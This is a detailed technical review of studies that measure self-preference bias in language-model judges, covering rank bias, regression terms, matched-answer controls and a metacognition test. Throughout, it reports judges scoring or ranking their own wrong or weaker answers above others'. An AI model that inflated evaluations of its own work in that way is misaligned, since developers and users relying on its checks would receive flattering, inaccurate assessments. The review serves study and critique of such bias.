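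Equal amounts of bias also produce different scores when the quality gap differs, because $\sigma$ flattens near 0 and 1. For example, one model derived from Qwen2.5-32B had a panel win rate of 49.0% and gave itself 53.8%. Another, QwQ-32B, had a panel win rate of 92.4% and gave itself 93.0%. The first model's DBG is eight times the second's, but only about twice as large when the win rates are converted to log-odds, the scale on which the method defines $b$.

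### Regression with a term for self-scoring

A regression can allow for judges that follow quality only loosely. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected answers from nine models to 596 prompts. Three trained people rated every answer on up to six qualities, such as completeness and conciseness, and the same nine models rated them too. The score that judge $j$ gives to model $m$'s answer to prompt $i$ on quality $d$ is

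$$\tilde S_{idmj} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S_{idm} + \gamma_j\,[m = j] + \lambda_{F(j)}\,[m \text{ is a relative of } j] + \eta_d + \varepsilon_{idmj}$$

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

- $S_{idm}$ is the average human rating, and $\beta_j$ is how closely the judge follows it. A judge that scores at random has a $\beta_j$ of 0, and also a $\gamma_j$ of 0.
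- $\delta_j$ is the judge's general leniency, and $\eta_d$ adjusts for qualities on which all judges score high or low.
- $\gamma_j$ is self-bias, the extra points the judge gives its own answers.
- $\lambda_{F(j)}$ is the extra for other models of the same family, such as an older Claude.

If $\beta_j = 0.8$, $\gamma_j = 0.25$, and the other terms are zero, a judge scores another model's answer of quality 0.5 at 0.40 and its own answer of the same quality at 0.65.

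For $\gamma_j$ to measure self-bias, the judge must have scored other models' answers as well as its own; otherwise $\gamma_j$ and $\delta_j$ cannot be estimated separately. The human ratings must measure quality independently of the judge. The slope relating the judge's scores to those ratings must be the same for its own answers as for others'. At a given human rating, the judge's own answers must also not differ from the rest in any other way that affects its scores. If a judge gives more credit for length than human raters do, and also writes long answers, $\gamma_j$ will include the effect of that difference.

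GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed positive self-bias. Two older Claude models showed almost none, and the small Llama 3 8B showed negative self-bias.

The human ratings are the weak point. The three raters gave identical scores 81% of the time, but most answers scored near the top of the scale. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, averaged only 0.28. This matters because a noisy rating removes only part of the difference in quality. If a share $\rho$ of the variation in the ratings reflects real quality, the regression estimates

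$$\hat\gamma_j \approx \gamma_j + \beta_j (1-\rho)\,\Delta_j$$

where $\Delta_j$ is how much better the judge's answers really are, on average, than the other models'. Taking 0.28 as the reliability of one rater, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.54, so 46% of the quality difference, multiplied by $\beta_j$, ends up in the estimate of self-bias. For a judge with $\beta_j = 0.8$ and answers that are 0.05 better, that is about 0.02. This is not negligible when the average scores lie mostly between 0.90 and 1.0.

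This kind of noise makes strong models look biased towards their own answers and weak models look biased against theirs. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B fit that pattern, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, another weaker model, does not.

### Ranking by the author and by a panel

Another option is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practising doctors had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without names and in random order. For each answer,

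$$\text{rank bias} = (\text{average rank from the seven outside judges}) - (\text{rank from its author})$$

Rank 1 is best, so a positive number means the model that wrote the answer ranked it higher than the other judges did. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality cancels out. The rank bias averaged 1.22 places and was positive for all eight judges. The study also compared scores from 0 to 5 in the same way. The two columns of places below follow from the published rank biases and win rates.

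| Judge | Place given by outside judges | Place given by itself | Rank bias | Score bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher. A strict judge can do both, because the score bias mixes self-preference with general leniency, which the regression would assign to $\delta_j$. General leniency doesn't affect ranks, because every judge assigns the same eight places.

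Using ranks limits how much self-preference can be measured. Outside judges placed Claude Opus 5 second on average, so it could gain at most about one place, and it gained 0.97. Its bias looks smaller than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it had almost no room to show more. Each judge's bias also affects the measurements of the others. When a judge moves its own answer up, it pushes the other seven down by the same total, so the outside rankings place each answer a little too low. Correcting for this reduces the average gain from 1.22 places to about 1.07.

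The method's weakest assumption is that a judge is biased if it disagrees with the panel about its own answer. A model that values thoroughness may write thorough answers and rank all thorough answers highly. Its rank bias would then be positive even though authorship did not affect its rankings. An outside standard is needed to tell whether the model or the panel judges the answers better, and the blinded physician review that could provide one is not complete.

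The study's family results suggest that shared taste matters a great deal. Judges placed answers from their own family, including their own, 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* says that this comparison can't separate a preference for one's own answers from a preference for the family's. But the two averages together allow a rough separation. Let $a$ be a judge's favour towards its own answers and $s$ its favour towards its sibling's, both measured against the six judges from other families. The family figure is the average of the two, and the sibling is one of the seven outside judges in the rank bias, so

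$$\frac{a+s}{2} = 1.27, \qquad a - \frac{s}{7} = 1.22$$

This gives $a \approx 1.39$ and $s \approx 1.16$, assuming both averages weight all judges equally. A judge favours its sibling's answers over 80% as much as its own. Most of the measured self-preference then comes from something the two related models share, such as a style or an idea of what a good answer contains.

Changing the task made less difference than changing the judge. When the researchers removed the scoring criteria and asked only for a ranking, the bias on 100 questions was 1.26 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and did not clearly depend on the length of the conversation. The average bias by medical specialty ranged from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine. These differences are weak evidence that domain affects the bias, because differences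 as large appeared 19% of the time when the researchers shuffled the specialty labels at random.

### Pairs of equal quality

Researchers can also select pairs of equally good answers, so that a fair judge should have no consistent reason to choose its own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval tasks. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. The researchers treated two answers to the same task as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

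Each judge saw its own answer and an equal one in both orders. Let $\rho$ be the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times. For a baseline, the judge also compared pairs written by two other models, with one answer designated as the target, and $\rho^{\text{null}}$ is the share in which it chose the target both times. The bias is

$$\beta = \rho - \rho^{\text{null}}$$

Eight models had a significant bias towards themselves under the study's test, and nine had a significant bias against themselves. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the largest positive bias, $0.741 - 0.434 = 0.307$, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest negative one, $0.193 - 0.422 = -0.229$.

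The baseline can't remove a judge's general tastes, for example in length or style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Their formula counts each outside pair twice, once with each answer as the target. A judge that gives the same verdict in both orders chooses the target in exactly one of those two counts, whatever its reason. The baseline is therefore half the share of outside pairs on which the judge is consistent, regardless of which answers it prefers. A judge that always prefers the shorter answer and always writes the shortest one would have $\rho = 1$, $\rho^{\text{null}} = 0.5$ and a bias of 0.5, without taking any account of who wrote each answer.

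The baseline also helps identify judges whose verdicts depend on the order of the answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a baseline of 0.007, which means that it gave consistent verdicts on only 1.4% of outside pairs. For nearly all the others, reversing the order changed the verdict, so the model's bias of −0.001 does not show that it was fair. Yang and colleagues guard against mistaking such inconsistency for fairness by testing judges on pairs of clearly unequal quality. This model chose the better answer in 51% of them, so they didn't count it as a competent judge.

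The method depends most on the claim that the paired answers are equal in quality. The two scorers differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the gap allowed within a pair. Some pairs will look equal only because the scorers overrated one answer or underrated the other, and on average this leaves the better model with the better answer. Given the scorers' rank correlation of 0.66, their average probably has a reliability of about 0.79, so roughly a fifth of the usual quality difference between two models would remain in the "equal" pairs. The researchers tried gaps from 0 to 0.75, but changing the gap does not remove this error, because the scores are just as noisy at a gap of 0.

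Three people sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality. Their groups agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs, which the researchers had chosen to be difficult. Residual differences in quality would make the better models look biased towards themselves, but they can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected its own good answers.

### Length, perplexity and self-recognition

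None of these methods rules out the possibility that a judge favors some property its own answers happen to have. The usual test is to stratify, which means sorting the answers into groups by that property and comparing the judge's own answers with other models' within each group. If the property explained the whole preference, the preference would disappear within the groups.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did this for judges that work through a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer either meets or fails. Twelve models acted as both authors and judges. In two of the three test sets, a program can check every criterion: IFEval has formatting instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench has software tests. The third, HealthBench, has medical conversations with criteria written by people, and there the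 researchers used the majority verdict of five judges as the truth. They looked only at criteria that an answer failed and measured how often the judge passed them anyway:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share for models of other families}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a judge that is lenient to everyone also gets 1.

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 as a judge passed 128 of its own 337 failed tests (38.0%) but only 1.9% of unrelated models' failed tests, a ratio of 20. Claude Haiku 4.5 also passed 38.0% of its own failures, but it passed 22.3% of the others', so its ratio was 1.7. The ratio can become very large when a judge passes few of other models' failures, but it can't rise far above 1 when the judge passes most of them. Gemma 3 4B passed almost 96% of other models' failures on IFEval, so its ratio could not have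 exceeded 1.04 even if it had passed all of its own. Ratios based on few failures are also imprecise. GPT-5 failed only 32 criteria on IFEval and, as a judge, passed seven of them, and its ratio of 1.47 has a confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53.

GPT-5 writes better programs than most of the other models, so its mistakes may be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all twelve judges were right about them. GPT-5's ratio stayed above 7 in every group except the easiest, where it passed none of its own failing programs. GPT-oss-120B's ratio was 6.0 overall but fell to 1.1 in one of the harder groups. Difficulty probably accounts for part of the overall ratios, but not for all of GPT-5's.

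Sorting by length gave a mixed result. In the table, the groups run from each judge's shortest quarter of answers to its longest.

| Test set | Shortest | Second | Third | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 1.07 | 1.22 | 1.17 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.90 | 3.12 | 2.66 | 5.32 |

If judges favoured themselves only because they wrote longer answers, every ratio would be close to 1. On LiveCodeBench, the preference clearly remains and grows with length. Pombal and colleagues suggest that longer outputs are harder to check. Length had no such consistent effect in the medical ranking study, where rank bias was smaller for unusually long answers to the doctors' questions and larger for unusually long consultations.

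Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and it is usually low for the model's own writing. Judges might therefore favor their own answers because the text is familiar. To test this, Pombal and colleagues divided all the answers given to each judge into quarters by perplexity. In the lowest quarter, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. Familiarity therefore doesn't seem to fully explain self-preference, at least on LiveCodeBench.

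The method fails in the higher quarters because the judges wrote hardly any of the answers there. The LiveCodeBench ratio was 17.6 in the third quarter, with a confidence interval from 0 to 44, and 0 in the fourth. For example, suppose a judge has 200 failures of its own and only two are in the highest quarter. It can pass neither, one or both of them, so its pass rate there can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If it passes 25% of the other models' failures in that quarter, the ratio can only be 0, 2 or 4.

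Statisticians call it a lack of overlap when some strata contain only the judge's own answers or only answers written by others. Those strata allow no comparison between the two kinds. A regression that includes perplexity will still produce a single estimate of self-preference, but it covers those strata by extending a line fitted to data from elsewhere. The data support a narrower claim about answers that the judge finds familiar, whoever wrote them. Collecting more answers of the same sort helps slowly, since only a few of them will supply the kind that a stratum lacks.

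Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, and the DBG scores of the Llama pair fell from 3.3 and 18.7 to 1.4 and 7.2. Their sum, which does not depend on the panel, fell from 22.0 to 8.6. Style is a plausible explanation for the drop. But if rewriting also made the two sets of answers more equal in quality, a judge that is poor at telling good answers from bad ones would have scored lower even if style had no effect.

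Claims about self-recognition need more caution. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether they had written each answer, then grouped the judges' own answers by the reply. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for answers the judge claimed as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. Recognition may cause a judge to favour its own answers, but a judge might equally claim programs because they look correct to it. Because the reply is also a judgment by the same judge, grouping answers by it can't show which explanation is right.

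### Changing only the stated author

An experiment can partly separate self-preference from answer quality by keeping the text the same and changing only what the prompt says about its author. Quality, length and style are then identical in both conditions, so any change in the verdict comes from the stated author.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* includes a version of this test. All eight judges ranked the answers to 200 of the questions twice, once without names and once with the true author of every answer shown. The average rank bias was 1.24 places without names and 1.15 with them. Showing the names reduced self-preference by about 8%, with a confidence interval for the change from −0.15 to −0.04 places. Self-preference fell for seven of the eight judges, but only the change for Claude Opus 5 was significant after correction for multiple tests.

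The result shows that judges favour their own answers even without names, but they may still recognise those answers. If a judge can already identify its own answer, the name adds no information, so adding it will have little effect. The names of the other seven models were also visible, so the judge's associations with those names may have contributed to the change.

True names have the further drawback that they never vary independently of the text. There are four possible combinations of text and name:

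| | Judge's own name | Another model's name |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own text | true | false |
| Another model's text | false | true |

True names fill only two of the four cells. With all four filled, the difference between columns gives the effect of the name for each kind of text, and comparing the two differences shows whether a name matters more when it is true. Other researchers have found that models can rate identical work higher when the prompt presents it as their own. That doesn't contradict the medical result, because a false name on someone else's text adds information that isn't in the text. The effect of the name doesn't measure a judge's preference for its own text in either design. In the medical study, that preference was already 1.24 places before any name appeared.

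## Self-preference on questions the judge gets wrong

If a judge picks its own wrong answer only because it can't tell which answer is right, it should pick other models' wrong answers just as often. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by repeating four earlier studies with an added control, using 16 judges and nine datasets. Most of what those studies had measured as self-preference also appeared when the wrong answer came from another model.

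### Undeserved votes and missed wins

In each comparison, the judge chooses between its own answer and a reference model's answer to the same question. An answer key, a software test or a panel of other models settles which is better. Bias is the judge's average probability of voting for itself minus the share of comparisons it deserved to win, which is the same subtraction as in DBG. It splits into two parts:

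$$\text{Bias} = (1-\text{Acc})\times\text{ILSP} - \text{Acc}\times(1-\text{LSP})$$

- Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's answer really is the better one.
- ILSP, for illegitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse.
- LSP, for legitimate self-preference, is the same probability when its answer is better.

Suppose a judge's answer is better in 80 of 100 comparisons. It votes for itself in 76 of those 80, so LSP is 95%, and in 10 of the other 20, so ILSP is 50%. Then

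$$0.20\times 0.50 - 0.80\times 0.05 = 0.10 - 0.04 = 0.06$$

The judge voted for its own answer 86 times, but its answer was better 80 times. If it had rejected ten of those 80 better answers instead of four, the bias would be zero, even though it would still accept half of its worse answers.

Only the ILSP term can contain harmful self-preference, so Roytburg and colleagues study it separately. It is close to the harmful rate that Chen, Wei and colleagues used, but with vote probabilities instead of counted votes. However, ILSP covers only questions on which the judge did worse than the reference model, which are the questions the judge is least able to assess. In 41 of 56 experiments, the judge's votes were less certain on these questions than on those where its own answer was better. An ILSP of 50% could come from either favouritism or random guessing.

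### Replacing the judge's answer with another model's

The control keeps the question, the reference answer and the judge, and changes only the losing answer.

1. Take a question on which the judge's answer lost to the reference answer.
2. Find another model whose answer to that question also lost to the same reference answer.
3. Ask the judge to compare its own answer with the reference answer in both orders, and average the probability it gives its own.
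4. Do the same with the other model's answer in place of the judge's. If several models qualify, average over them.
5. Subtract the second probability from the first.

If a judge assigns a probability of 60% to its own wrong answer and 45% to another model's wrong answer, the excess on that question is 15 percentage points. A hard question or a poor reference answer affects both probabilities, so subtracting one from the other removes much of that effect.

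A paired t-test then shows whether the average excess is larger than chance would produce. With $\bar\Delta$ for the mean excess over $N$ questions and $s_\Delta$ for its standard deviation,

$$t = \frac{\bar\Delta}{s_\Delta/\sqrt{N}}$$

The test is one-sided, so it can detect only an excess in the judge's favour.

### What remained after the control

The judges were seven Qwen2.5 models, five Llama models from versions 3.1 to 4, two Gemma 2 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Across 37,448 comparisons, an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared in the control, and about half of the results remained statistically significant. The table shows eight of the 54 combinations of judge and task. The control column is calculated from the two published rates.

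| Judge and task | Votes for own worse answer | Votes for matched answer | Excess | Items | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH-500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 | 0.0004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.7% | 40.3% | +9.4 | 29 | 0.051 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 | < 0.0001 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 | 210 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Python | 29.6% | 28.6% | +1.0 | 107 | 0.014 |
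| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval | 39.1% | 32.3% | +6.8 | 2,038 | < 0.0001 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 | 1,476 | 0.992 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 | 0.98 |

The control is most convincing for very weak judges. Qwen2.5-0.5B had a very high DBG score, but it gave its own losing answers 49.8% and other models' losing answers 50.0%, so it was guessing.

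The 89.6% appears to be a plain average of the relative reductions, since the 50 combinations other than news summaries average 89.5%. A large bias can remain after a large reduction. Qwen2.5-72B's figure on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell by 63%, yet the model still gave its own wrong answers 1.6 times the probability it gave other models' wrong answers. A judge could show a 50% reduction while choosing its own wrong answers twice as often as anyone else's. According to the conference's lay summary of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 89.6% is the share of reported instances in which the signature of true self-preference is absent, but that can't be right if half of the results remain significant.

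The average also combines opposite effects. In 28 of the 54 combinations, the judge significantly favoured its own worse answers. In another 13, the p-value is 0.98 or higher, so a test in the opposite direction would have shown that the judge favoured the matched answers. Some of these differences are tiny, such as Qwen2.5-0.5B's, but others exceed 20 points.

Roytburg and colleagues also report that the control changes which judges look most biased. In their text, they give the example of Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval falling from the highest rate, 49%, to the second lowest, 3.2%. In their table, however, it falls from 39.1%, the fifth highest, to 6.8%, the fourth highest. A better example from the table is Qwen2.5-32B, which had the lowest rate of the eight AlpacaEval judges before the control, 22.3%, and the second-highest excess after it, 11.9 points.

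The paper's text and table are also hard to reconcile on whether judges become fairer when they reason before voting. Roytburg and colleagues describe the evidence as inconsistent and report a rise in self-preference on MMLU. Four of the five judges they tested did vote for their own wrong MMLU answers more often with reasoning. But the excess over matched answers fell for all five, for example from 23.3 to 9.7 points for Llama 3.3 70B. Across the three tasks with an answer key, the excess fell in 11 of 15 judge-task pairs, though for Qwen2.5-14B on MATH-500 it rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points. This is only weak evidence that reasoning helps, because the two conditions used different numbers of questions, with several times more MMLU items in the reasoning condition.

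### Counting significant results

The number of significant results depends on how many items each judge failed as well as on how biased it was. Qwen2.5-7B's excess of 9.4 points on MATH-500 was not significant at the 5% level with 29 items, but Llama 3.1 8B's excess of 1.0 point on the Python exercises was significant with 107. A reader who saw only which results were significant would conclude that Llama was the biased judge.

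Standard deviations calculated from the published figures are about 30 points for Qwen and 4.6 for Llama, so Qwen's result was also noisier. Even so, swapping the sample sizes would make Qwen's result significant and Llama's non-significant. With 107 items, Qwen's standard error would be 2.9 points and its p-value about 0.001. With 29 items, Llama's standard error would be 0.9 points and its p-value about 0.13. A non-significant result from a small sample may therefore reflect low power, meaning a low probability of detecting an effect that exists.

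This problem is worst for strong judges, because they make few mistakes to study. On MATH-500, Llama 3.2 3B supplied 144 items and Qwen2.5-72B only 20. The p-value for Qwen2.5-72B implies a confidence interval of roughly 10 to 30 points for its excess, which excludes zero but is too wide to show whether the bias is modest or severe. Against individual reference models, the excess ranged from 4.9 points with Mistral 7B to 38.8 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the test included the same question for several reference models, the items were not independent and the true interval is wider.

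With 54 tests, a few results would be significant by chance even if no judge were biased. Under a strict correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, 19 of the 28 significant results remain. Many judges therefore still show self-preference after the control, provided that the matched answers are a fair comparison.

### Whether the matched answers are equally bad

The matching ensures only that both answers were marked wrong against the same reference, so a solution with one slip in the last line can be matched with an incoherent one. If the judge's own wrong answers are better than the answers they are matched with, a fair judge will appear to favour itself.

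This probably happens more often with strong judges. A judge near the top of the pool has few models above it, and those models get few of the same questions wrong, so its matched answers come mostly from weaker models, while a weak judge's come mostly from stronger ones. Uneven matching alone would therefore make large models look biased towards themselves and small models against themselves, which broadly matches the results.

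Roytburg and colleagues reply that the matching balances ability well on average. A judge's win rate had a correlation of 0.85 with the average win rate of the models that supplied its matched answers, and the points lay close to the line of equality. The average excess also stayed about the same however many matched answers each question had. But even when two models have similar win rates, one model's wrong answer to a question may be more plausible than the other's.

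A judge that works out a wrong answer of 12 will tend to find 12 convincing, whoever wrote it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges inflate the accuracy of weaker models by accepting wrong answers that match their own. A judge would nearly always reach its own answer again, but another model's wrong answer is often different. So even when the two models are equally able, the judge could accept its own wrong answers more often than the other model's without preferring its own authorship or style.

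Two of the robustness checks address these objections. In one, Roytburg and colleagues kept only matched answers that reached the same wrong final answer as the judge, so that only the reasoning differed. In the other, they kept only answers from the two models closest to the judge in accuracy. The table gives the excess in points for five of the eleven judges, averaged across MATH-500, MMLU and the Python exercises, with standard errors in brackets.

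| Judge | All matched answers | Same wrong answer | Two closest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 (1.7) | 7.9 (2.5) | 7.9 (3.8) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 (1.7) | 11.8 (2.4) | 3.9 (3.9) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4 (1.8) | 13.5 (2.3) | 2.1 (3.2) |
| Gemma 2 27B | −6.8 (1.8) | −4.1 (2.7) | 3.2 (3.8) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −5.2 (1.4) | −4.8 (2.1) | −6.1 (1.0) |

The same-answer check is the study's best evidence that some self-preference is real. For the two largest Qwen judges and Llama 3.3 70B, the excess remains well above zero even when both answers reach the same wrong conclusion. A shared mistake can't explain that, at least in mathematics and multiple choice. Programs have no single final answer to match, and two of them can fail the same test for different reasons. The judges may still prefer their own answers because of the style of reasoning, not because they wrote them.

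The check on accuracy supports the effect less strongly. When the comparison is limited to models of similar ability, only Qwen2.5-72B still shows a positive excess of about two standard errors. Uneven matching may have produced part of the original effect, but the standard errors are also larger in this check, so a real effect can't be ruled out.

Roytburg and colleagues call these results consistent and count two judges whose excess changed sign, but the full table contains four, including Gemma 2 27B. The column for all matched answers also conflicts with the main results, in which Gemma 2 27B has a small positive excess on each of the three tasks. The differences between columns are therefore more informative than the exact values.

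Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the analysis without matched answers from other models in the judge's family. If judges favour their siblings, including those answers raises the control rate and hides self-preference. Leaving them out made little difference, which is surprising given how strongly judges favoured their siblings in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*.

Their comparison of vote entropy is weaker evidence than it seems. Entropy measures how undecided a vote is, from 0 for a certain choice to 1 for an even split. On questions the judge had failed, the entropy of its votes was similar whether it judged its own answer or a matched one, with a correlation of 0.85. The researchers interpret this as evidence that self-preference does not drive the uncertainty. But entropy is the same for a probability of 70% as for 30%. A judge that always gave its own wrong answers a probability of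 70% and other models' wrong answers 30% would be heavily biased but show no difference in entropy.

### Questions that both models fail

The test includes a question only if at least one other model also lost to the reference. This excludes mistakes that only the judge made, so the remaining questions are more likely to be hard for many models, contain a common trap or have an error in the answer key.

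Errors in the answer key bias the excess towards zero. If the key is wrong and both models gave the correct answer, a competent judge will vote for both, and the difference will be zero however much the judge favours itself on other questions. Self-preference could be larger or smaller on mistakes unique to the judge than on shared ones, and the control can't measure it on the unique ones. Those mistakes matter in practice because a developer who uses a model to check its own work needs it to catch the errors that other models would not have made.

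The selection and scoring may also explain why the reproduction's rates before the control are lower than the original's. For Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics, the rate is 54.1%, compared with 86% in the study by Chen, Wei and colleagues. The 20-point excess therefore can't simply replace the earlier 86%.

### When models decide which answer is worse

AlpacaEval, translation and truthfulness have no answer key to show which answer is worse, so Roytburg and colleagues used the majority vote of Chen, Wang and colleagues' three-model panel. They counted an answer as worse if at least two of the models voted against it, though some of those answers will really be better.

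Errors in the labels don't cancel out in the control. For example, suppose a panel mislabels 10% of comparisons at random, and a strong judge's answer is truly better in 80 of 100. The panel will record 26 losses for the judge, eight of which are really wins. A weaker model whose answer is truly better in 40 will have 58 recorded losses, four of which are really wins. If the two models' results are independent and the judge always votes for the better answer, it will vote for itself in 31% of its recorded losses and for the weaker model in 7% of the matched ones, an excess of 24 points without any bias. The largest excess on AlpacaEval is 22.9 points, for Gemma 2 9B.

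Roytburg and colleagues defend the panel by reporting its internal agreement, measured by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.60 to 0.68 between pairs of panel members and 0.77 to 0.84 between each member and the majority. Agreement with the majority is high partly because each member casts one of the three votes.

Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they are right. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, and all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. For $k$ judges with an average error correlation $r$, the effective number is

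$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With three judges, these two correlations give values of 2.1 and 1.7. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking a panel against a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes the judges share.

The results for news summaries depend on the judgments of a single model, GPT-5.2, whose prompt the researchers tuned on a small set of human judgments. GPT-4 gave its own losing summaries far less support than the matched summaries from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B. Those models are all newer than GPT-4 and possibly better at summarising. If GPT-5.2 also favours summaries by its own family, it would mark down only the poorest of GPT-4's. Either a difference in summary quality or this bias would push GPT-4's excess support for its own summaries below zero, so the result is not good evidence that GPT-4 underrates them.

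Roytburg and colleagues call for human labels in future work. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, includes human labels but makes little use of them in measuring self-preference. It subtracts the human preference for a related model's answers from the judge's, then subtracts the same difference for six control judges. If all the judges saw the same comparisons, the human figure cancels out, leaving the judge's preference minus the control judges'. On that measure, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers by 7.6 points, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 10.1. To test for harmful self-preference, researchers would have to use the human labels to select comparisons in which people preferred the other answer to the judge's own.

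### Newer judges

Most of the judges in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published the matched-answer test for the leading models of 2026. Such a test would need harder questions, since a model that solves nearly every MATH-500 problem has almost no failures to match. Yang and colleagues tested more recent judges, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but used pairs of supposedly equal quality rather than questions the judge had failed.

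*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* covers ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a task with no right answers. Each model repeatedly picked 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and all ten scored every selection from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made it. The models wrote no text of their own, so writing style could not affect the scores. A regression adjusted for each judge's leniency and for the quality of each model's selections. Average self-preference was 0.18 points with all ten judges and 0.00 after excluding two that gave nearly every selection one of two adjacent scores.

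Self-preference averaged zero, but when the researchers let the effect differ between judges, it varied by 0.4 to 0.6 points, so some judges probably favoured their own selections and others did the reverse. Telling a judge that a selection was its own rather than another model's raised the score by 0.43 points, and the effect was about the same when the label was false.

The medical rankings in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* are harder to attribute to guesswork. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own at 1.7. Uncertainty about medicine could explain its disagreement with the other judges, but not why that disagreement so consistently favoured its own answers.

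## Self-knowledge across question formats and kinds of knowledge

In Roytburg and colleagues' matched-answer test, much of the apparent self-preference came from judges that couldn't identify the right answer. Such a judge would do less harm if it detected its own uncertainty and passed the question on. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested whether models can do this, using 17 models from six companies, the newest of which date from August 2025.

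### The Delegate Game

When a model states its confidence, it may be repeating how people usually write about that kind of question. Ackerman therefore adapted a method from animal research that lets an animal skip a trial when it is unsure.

1. The model answers every question in a baseline test, and the researcher records which answers are right.
2. A new prompt shows the model 50 other questions from the same set, its own answers to them, and whether a simulated teammate got each one right.
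3. The model sees a question from the baseline test again and either answers it or hands it to the teammate. The goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible.

A model that can identify which questions it can answer will mostly hand over to a teammate the questions it got wrong in the baseline test. Almost all the models handed over more questions when the teammate was better, so they were using the feedback, but few used it well. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 and its teammate together answered more questions correctly than the better of the two would have alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

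### Two sets that differ in two ways

The experiments began with two existing question sets, GPQA (multiple-choice science questions that require reasoning) and SimpleQA (short-answer factual questions). The first measure of success was accuracy lift, the model's accuracy on the questions it kept minus its baseline accuracy on all of them.

*How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, an interim report on the experiments, found a significant lift on GPQA for six of nine models, typically about 25 points. On SimpleQA, only Sonnet 3.5 showed a significant lift, and only barely. A second report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, extended the comparison to eleven models. Eight succeeded on GPQA and two on SimpleQA.

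*How Self-Aware Are LLMs?* suggested that models get a feeling of familiarity from seeing the right answer among the options, which a short-answer question doesn't offer. But the multiple-choice and short-answer sets differ in the kind of knowledge they test as well as in format, so the results fit equally well with models having less insight into their memory for facts than into their reasoning.

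Ackerman separated the two by creating the missing combinations. GPSA contains the GPQA questions without their options. SimpleMC contains the SimpleQA questions with wrong options written by Claude Opus 4. With $a$ to $d$ standing for a model's lift on each set, the design is:

| | Multiple choice | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPQA: $a$ | GPSA: $b$ |
| Facts | SimpleMC: $c$ | SimpleQA: $d$ |

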